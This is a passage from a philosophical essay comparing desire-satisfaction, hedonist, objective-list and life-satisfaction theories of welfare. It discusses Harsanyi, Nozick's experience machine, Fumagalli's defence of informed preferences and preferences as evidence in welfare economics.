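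The other reason is better, but a hedonist can ask in return for an argument that makes Peter's wants the measure of his good. Harsanyi also corrects people's wants, counting only fully informed preferences and excluding those that come from compulsion or self-deception. If most people who know about some benefit value it highly, and one man has no interest in it, Harsanyi thinks we may reasonably assume that the man would value it too if he knew more, unless something prevents him from enjoying it. Other people's preferences are then only evidence of the man's informed preferences, which remain the criterion. But the man will find this hard to distinguish from being overruled. Harsanyi notes that a person can work out his own informed preferences only from the information he has, so they will coincide with his actual ones.

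### Goods that leave a person cold

Peter Railton, who proposed the informed adviser, held that what is good for a person must be able to attract that person, at least if he were rational and aware. Denying this, he wrote in a passage quoted in Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Railton (2003) explains in *Facts and values* that he is concerned with nonmoral value, the kind people argue about when they ask which lives are good to lead or what is desirable as an end in itself.

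Railton's requirement implies that nothing is good for a woman unless it can attract her, and Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit her by giving her things that will never interest her. But the requirement doesn't imply that everything she wants is good for her, so it gives desire theorists less than they need. Someone could accept it and hold that friendship benefits only people who can care about it, and that counting blades of grass benefits nobody. Fanciullo thinks hedonists should accept the requirement too. Because it concerns attraction, it also doesn't support counting every want in the broad sense, such as the disposition of Quinn's man to turn on radios.

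Sarch, in *Internalism about a person's good*, takes the requirement to be roughly that something can be good in itself for a person only if he is capable of caring about it, and concludes that its prospects are poor. How demanding the requirement is depends on what "capable" means. A teenager who cares about nothing may be capable of loving music if someone teaches him to play. If that is enough, a list of objective goods easily meets the requirement, since nearly everyone is capable of caring about knowledge and friends. If he must already care, the requirement is much closer to the desire theory but also much easier to doubt.

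### Wants and the natural world

Another argument is that the desire theory fits a scientific view of the world. Heathwood describes one way to find room for value in such a view, by identifying value with whatever produces certain responses in certain observers. Being good for a person might then just be the property of being desired by that person. We would need no facts about welfare beyond those that psychologists can study.

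But pleasure belongs to the natural world as much as desire does, and so do friendship and knowledge. It may be harder to explain in natural terms why these things are good for people, but the same is true of getting what they want. A desire theorist can answer that being good for someone and being desired by them are one property, as water and H₂O are one substance. A hedonist can say the same of being good for someone and being pleasant for them. The argument counts against theories that place goodness beyond nature, but it does not favour wants over pleasure.

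Heathwood mentions a related argument from reasons. If people have reason only to satisfy their desires, and they always have some reason to do what is good for them, it seems that satisfying their desires must be what is good for them. Anyone who thinks that the unsympathetic man at the pond has a reason to save the child will reject the first premise.

### Why friendship and knowledge seem good

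Pleasure, knowledge and friendship seem good for people, and nearly everyone wants them. Heathwood suggests that they seem good because people want them. If so, philosophers' lists of objective goods are really lists of things that people commonly want.

According to Harsanyi, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held the reverse, that people want friends because they understand that friendship is good for them. Harsanyi objects that Scanlon, by his own admission, can't explain what makes the things on his list good. Harsanyi thinks the explanation is obvious: human beings have a basic desire for these things because of their shared nature and needs. He imagines solitary creatures who don't desire company and can't enjoy it. They might find friends useful, but friendship would have no value for them in itself.

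The creatures in this example neither want company nor enjoy it, so a hedonist can say that friendship does them no good because they don't enjoy it. We need a case in which someone has one without the other. Suppose a widower wants to be left alone, but a neighbour keeps calling round and he finds that he enjoys her visits. The visits seem good for him. A desire theorist can agree if the widower has come to want the visits while they last, but then we can't tell whether the wanting or the enjoyment explains the benefit.

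Some desire theorists deny that there are two explanations here. On their view, as Heathwood puts it, an experience is pleasant, roughly, when the person having it wants to be having it. If so, hedonism may turn out to be a desire theory. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling, Heathwood doubts that it is good for someone who has no interest in it.

### The tank, the bus driver and the artist

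Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a tank where a person floats with electrodes attached to her brain. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there, and she thinks and feels that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly and picks her next two years of experiences from a large library. Nozick thinks we would not plug in for life. He says we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them, and we want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone in a tank is "an indeterminate blob".

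If only experiences matter, the tank should be at least as good for her as an ordinary life. A desire theorist can explain what is missing: she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. Someone who includes achievement on a list of goods can explain it too.

People's refusal to plug into the experience machine does not by itself refute hedonism. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) points out that the argument also needs the premise that people necessarily desire whatever contributes most to their own well-being. That premise is false if anyone ever knowingly sacrifices his own well-being. It is also so close to the desire theory that a desire theorist who uses it against hedonism assumes much of what he is trying to prove.

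In 1989, Nozick described a case that avoids this problem. A man's life is full of satisfactions, but they all depend on deceptions he will never detect. Critics only pretend to admire his work, and his children secretly detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our children, however happy it felt. That judgment is about what is good for someone else, so it doesn't depend on whether people always want what is best for themselves.

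Nozick says that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. He does not conclude that welfare consists in getting what one wants. If a man wants only pleasant experiences, the desire theory implies that the tank is ideal for him, but Nozick would say that he is missing something important. The tank is also a problem for the version of the desire theory on which people benefit when they believe they have got what they want, because the woman in the tank believes she has written her novel.

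Objective-list theories have trouble with people who don't care about the goods on the list. Suppose a retired bus driver has no interest in history. His nephew teaches him the causes of the Thirty Years' War, and he neither enjoys nor minds learning them. If knowledge is good for everyone, he is now better off. Heathwood thinks it is at least as plausible that such a person gains nothing. A hedonist would agree, so the case counts against the list without favouring wants over pleasure. The list's defender can also say that a good benefits people only if they take an interest in it.

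Life satisfaction theories are closely related to the desire theory. They hold that a person is well off to the extent that she judges her life as a whole to be going well. Suppose Paul, the struggling artist, is miserable in his studio but thinks his life is going as it should. A life satisfaction theorist would say that he is doing well, while a hedonist might say that he would be better off going to business school. A desire theorist who counts only what people want for their lives as a whole will usually agree with the life satisfaction theorist.

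Harsanyi goes further and says that identifying a person's utility with his satisfaction with his life is exactly equivalent to identifying it with the satisfaction of his actual preferences. The two are equivalent only if the person knows how far the world meets his preferences. The deceived man is satisfied with a life in which many of his preferences are frustrated. Harsanyi avoids this problem in his own theory by considering how satisfied the man would be if he were well informed and had informed preferences.

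| | Hedonism | Objective list | Life satisfaction | Desire theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the tank who wanted to write a real novel | As well off as if she had written it | Worse off, if achievement is on the list | As well off, unless her judgement has to be informed | Worse off, unless believing she wrote it is enough |
| Man in the tank who wants only pleasant experiences | Well off | Missing something | Well off, if he is satisfied with such a life | Well off |
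| Bus driver who learns history | No better off | Better off, if knowledge is on the list | No better off | No better off |
| Baby who is warm and fed | Well off | Well off, if comfort or health is on the list | No answer, as she has no view of her life | Well off |

The desire theory does well on these cases, but the man who counts grass is as much a problem for it as the tank is for hedonism. Even if it does best overall, it may be false. Someone might weigh all the cases and give the desire theory a 35 per cent chance of being right, hedonism and objective lists 25 per cent each, and life satisfaction 15 per cent. She could truthfully say that no better account is available and still think the desire theory is probably false.

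### A definition with no rivals

Hedonists and their opponents can all accept that every action aims at satisfying a want in the broad sense, because that claim is compatible with every answer in the table. It doesn't compete with those answers, so it can't be a better account than any of them. To compete with hedonism, a defender of the definition has to say that satisfying wants is what makes a life go well, or what people ought to pursue, and neither of those claims is true by definition.

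His best answer is that the definition is a proposal for using a word, and that we should judge it by its usefulness. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), called such a proposal an explication. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that is similar enough to take its place. The new concept should also be fruitful, meaning that we can state many general truths with it, and as simple as these other aims allow. Carnap's example was the concept of a fish. People once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them, because it let them say much more about all the animals it covers. The zoologists didn't have to show that earlier speakers had misunderstood their own word.

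Utility in decision theory meets Carnap's standards well. It is exact, and economists can use it to prove theorems and make predictions that can be tested against people's choices. The broad sense of "want", which covers both duty and attraction, is useful here because both affect what people choose. It is less useful for judging how well off someone is, because it hides Butler's distinction between looking after oneself and ruining oneself for a friend.

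Harsanyi similarly defends his notion of informed satisfaction as a construct of "considerable analytical usefulness". He says one advantage is that it uses only a person's present preferences, which avoids difficulties about people whose preferences change. But a theory of welfare should settle whether Paul's good depends partly on what he would want as a banker, and the convenience of ignoring his later preferences doesn't make them irrelevant.

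Some economists claim to use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking, as Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Nobody can refute them, but if they tell a government that a policy will increase welfare, ministers will take this as a reason to adopt it. The term's usefulness for describing choices is not a reason to adopt the policy.

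### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli uses "welfare" in its ordinary sense of what is good in itself for a person, and argues that it consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. These are the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, and they need not be completely informed or perfectly consistent. He thinks the usual criticisms cast doubt on theories based on all actual preferences, and on theories based on what people would prefer with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. He defends his own theory against five objections.

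Sugden and other economists object that such theories imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, for which there is no psychological evidence. Fumagalli replies that we can set conditions on preferences without supposing that any inner agent has them. He cites an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, on which one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a diner orders soup when soup is at the top of the menu, and salad when salad is. The approach leaves open which is better for her, unless one of her choices was a demonstrable mistake, such as ordering the soup believing it had no meat when the menu said it did. This reply avoids assuming an inner agent but doesn't solve Sen's problem. If a man never goes to a party when he could visit a colleague in hospital, the approach implies that visiting is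 better for him, even if he goes only out of duty.

Critics also doubt that economists can work out what anyone's informed preferences are, since there is often more than one way to resolve a conflict between preferences. Fumagalli answers that people are rarely so inconsistent that the task is impossible. Economists can start from the choices that are consistent, and experiments show that people are often willing to revise intransitive choices once they notice them. Researchers can also track people's eyes to see which options they looked at, or ask factual questions to check that they understood the choice. If the wording of a question affects the answer, they can use a range of answers. Suppose a woman would pay between 8 and 12 euros towards a park, depending on the wording. She would gain from the park if it cost her 5 euros and lose if it cost her 15, but at 10 euros it would be uncertain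 whether she gained or lost.

This is sensible practical advice, but Fumagalli concedes that economists typically have to make assumptions about welfare, including value judgements, to reconstruct informed preferences. He attributes this to the notion of welfare, which combines facts and values, rather than to a fault in his theory. But if we need a view of what is good for the woman to identify her informed preferences, those preferences cannot fully explain what is good for her.

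Another objection is that economists mean different things by "preference", including patterns of choice and states of mind. Fumagalli replies that requiring preferences to be informed and consistent rules out some meanings, and that different meanings may suit different models and policies. This is reasonable for economists who build models, but a theory of what welfare consists in can't vary the meaning as freely. We have to decide whether preferences are choices or attractions before we can use the theory to judge whether the man who gave away the last slice of pizza gained.

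Some critics would replace preferences with something more basic. They argue that people form preferences by reasoning from more fundamental desires, or that neuroscientists could find a better guide to welfare in the brain. Fumagalli answers that economists can instead refine the notion of preference, for instance by separating preferences that depend on beliefs about an option's consequences from those that don't. He adds that theorists disagree about which desires are fundamental, and that the same brain process can contribute to choices with very different effects on welfare. If no better account is available, economists may be justified in continuing to use preferences, but it doesn't follow that welfare consists in satisfying them.

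The philosopher Richard Kraut denies that something is good for a person simply because he prefers it, even when the preference is informed and considered. Fumagalli replies that his own theory leaves room for many other goods, because friendship or health can be part of a person's welfare by satisfying informed preferences. He grants that people dispute some cases, such as preferences satisfied without the person's knowledge, but says that many cases are undisputed and that every theory has disputed ones. He also says that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". A woman with inconsistent preferences, who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, might pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink she started with.

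In most of the undisputed cases, all the main theories agree that the person benefits, so these cases don't show that the benefit consists in satisfying a preference. The argument about payoffs assumes its conclusion if the payoffs are just satisfied preferences. If they are something else, such as health or pleasure, then welfare is that other thing, and satisfying preferences is a means to it or a sign of it.

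### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that preferences are only evidence of welfare. They are discussing cost-benefit analysis, which measures welfare by how much people are willing to pay for things. They think it obvious that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences, but that economists can still use preferences to measure it when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Under those conditions, preferences reliably indicate what is good for people, whatever that turns out to be.

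Economists once held a similar view. According to Heathwood, A. C. Pigou wrote in 1920 that welfare consists of states of consciousness, and proposed measuring them indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists three assumptions under which choices are evidence of well-being. People must have true beliefs about their feasible alternatives, be competent judges of what is good for them, and be aiming at their own well-being. A man choosing reading glasses for himself probably meets all three. The woman with the cherry allergy is a poor judge of whether the pie will be good for her, and the woman who painted her neighbour's fence was not aiming at her own good.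 Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of welfare. Barry would disagree, since he thinks satisfying the wants people actually have is valuable.

Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that this defence of welfare economics is incomplete because Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are in some other sense our best evidence of well-being. Fumagalli adds that it is hard to establish whether preferences are reliable without a particular theory of welfare to check them against. He also notes that Hausman has acknowledged people often fail to meet all the conditions.

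We can partly answer this by looking at cases where nearly all theories agree. Nearly every theory implies that a man who can't read the newspaper is better off with glasses that suit him, so we can check whether people choose the right glasses without first deciding which theory is true. The difficulty remains when the theories disagree. Harsanyi repeats a story from Griffin about Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather "think in torment" than not think clearly. Freud's preference is evidence of what was good for him only if he was a competent judge of it. A hedonist may deny that he was, because Freud gave up relief from pain for something other than pleasure, and we can't answer the hedonist by pointing to what Freud preferred.
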